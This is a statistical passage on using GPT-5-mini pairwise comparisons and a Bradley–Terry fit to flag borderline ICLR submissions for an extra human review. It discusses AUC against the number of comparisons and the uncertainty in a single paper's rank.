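Epstein and colleagues already use a Bradley–Terry fit. They propose that large conferences use a language model to find papers near the acceptance cutoff before reviewing starts, and give those papers an extra human reviewer. To test this, they took 1,000 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025 and paired them at random in 40 rounds. GPT-5-mini read the first ten pages of both papers in each of the 20,000 pairs and chose one.

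Their intervals are for the policy. They marked 30% of the papers as borderline according to the model, and 41% of these were also borderline by the reviewers' scores and the conference's decisions. Random selection would give 30%. They also estimated that one review changes the decision 2.4 percentage points more often for a borderline paper than for others, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 4.5. Together, these figures imply about 24 better decisions at a conference with 30,000 submissions. The interval for the 2.4-point estimate alone gives a range of 3 to 45 better decisions. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation removes each review of a paper in turn and treats the results as independent.

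The papers' scores have no intervals, but the published results allow a rough estimate of their uncertainty. The second column below shows the chance that a random accepted paper ranks above a random rejected one (the AUC, which is 0.5 for a random ranking). The third column comes from a simple model that assumes the judge's true scores and the sampling errors are both normal, with error variance inversely proportional to the number of comparisons. With one fitted ratio between the two variances, the model reproduces all five AUC values to within 0.01.

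| Comparisons per paper | AUC | Share of score variance that reflects the judge's real preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.652 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.686 | 67% |
| 20 | 0.701 | 80% |
| 30 | 0.705 | 86% |
| 40 | 0.708 | 89% |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | about 0.72 | 100% |

Unlimited comparisons would raise the AUC by only about 0.01. The rest of the gap between the AUC and 1 comes from the judge's disagreement with the conference and from chance in the conference's own decisions. A better judge might help more than extra rounds. In a test on 20 papers, about eight of the ten that GPT-5 placed in the borderline half were also in the half that humans considered borderline. An older DeepSeek model matched about five, as a random choice would. With so few papers, the difference between the models could easily be luck.

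More comparisons would hardly improve the AUC, but the rank of any single paper remains uncertain. In the same model, the 95% interval for a paper at the acceptance cutoff, 366th of 1,000, runs from about 150th to about 640th. Even if the judge's preferences are taken as correct, such a paper has only about a three-in-four chance of belonging in the borderline 30%. A conference that needs only a rough band can accept this uncertainty, because misplacing a paper affects only one review. The same scores would be far too imprecise for deciding which papers to accept, and Epstein and colleagues leave those decisions entirely to people.

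The standard errors would require no further comparisons, since they come from the fit that produced the scores. They would also show when a shorter run has too few comparisons. After five rounds, at least 60 of the 1,000 papers would be expected to have won or lost every comparison, and without a penalty the fit gives those papers no finite score.
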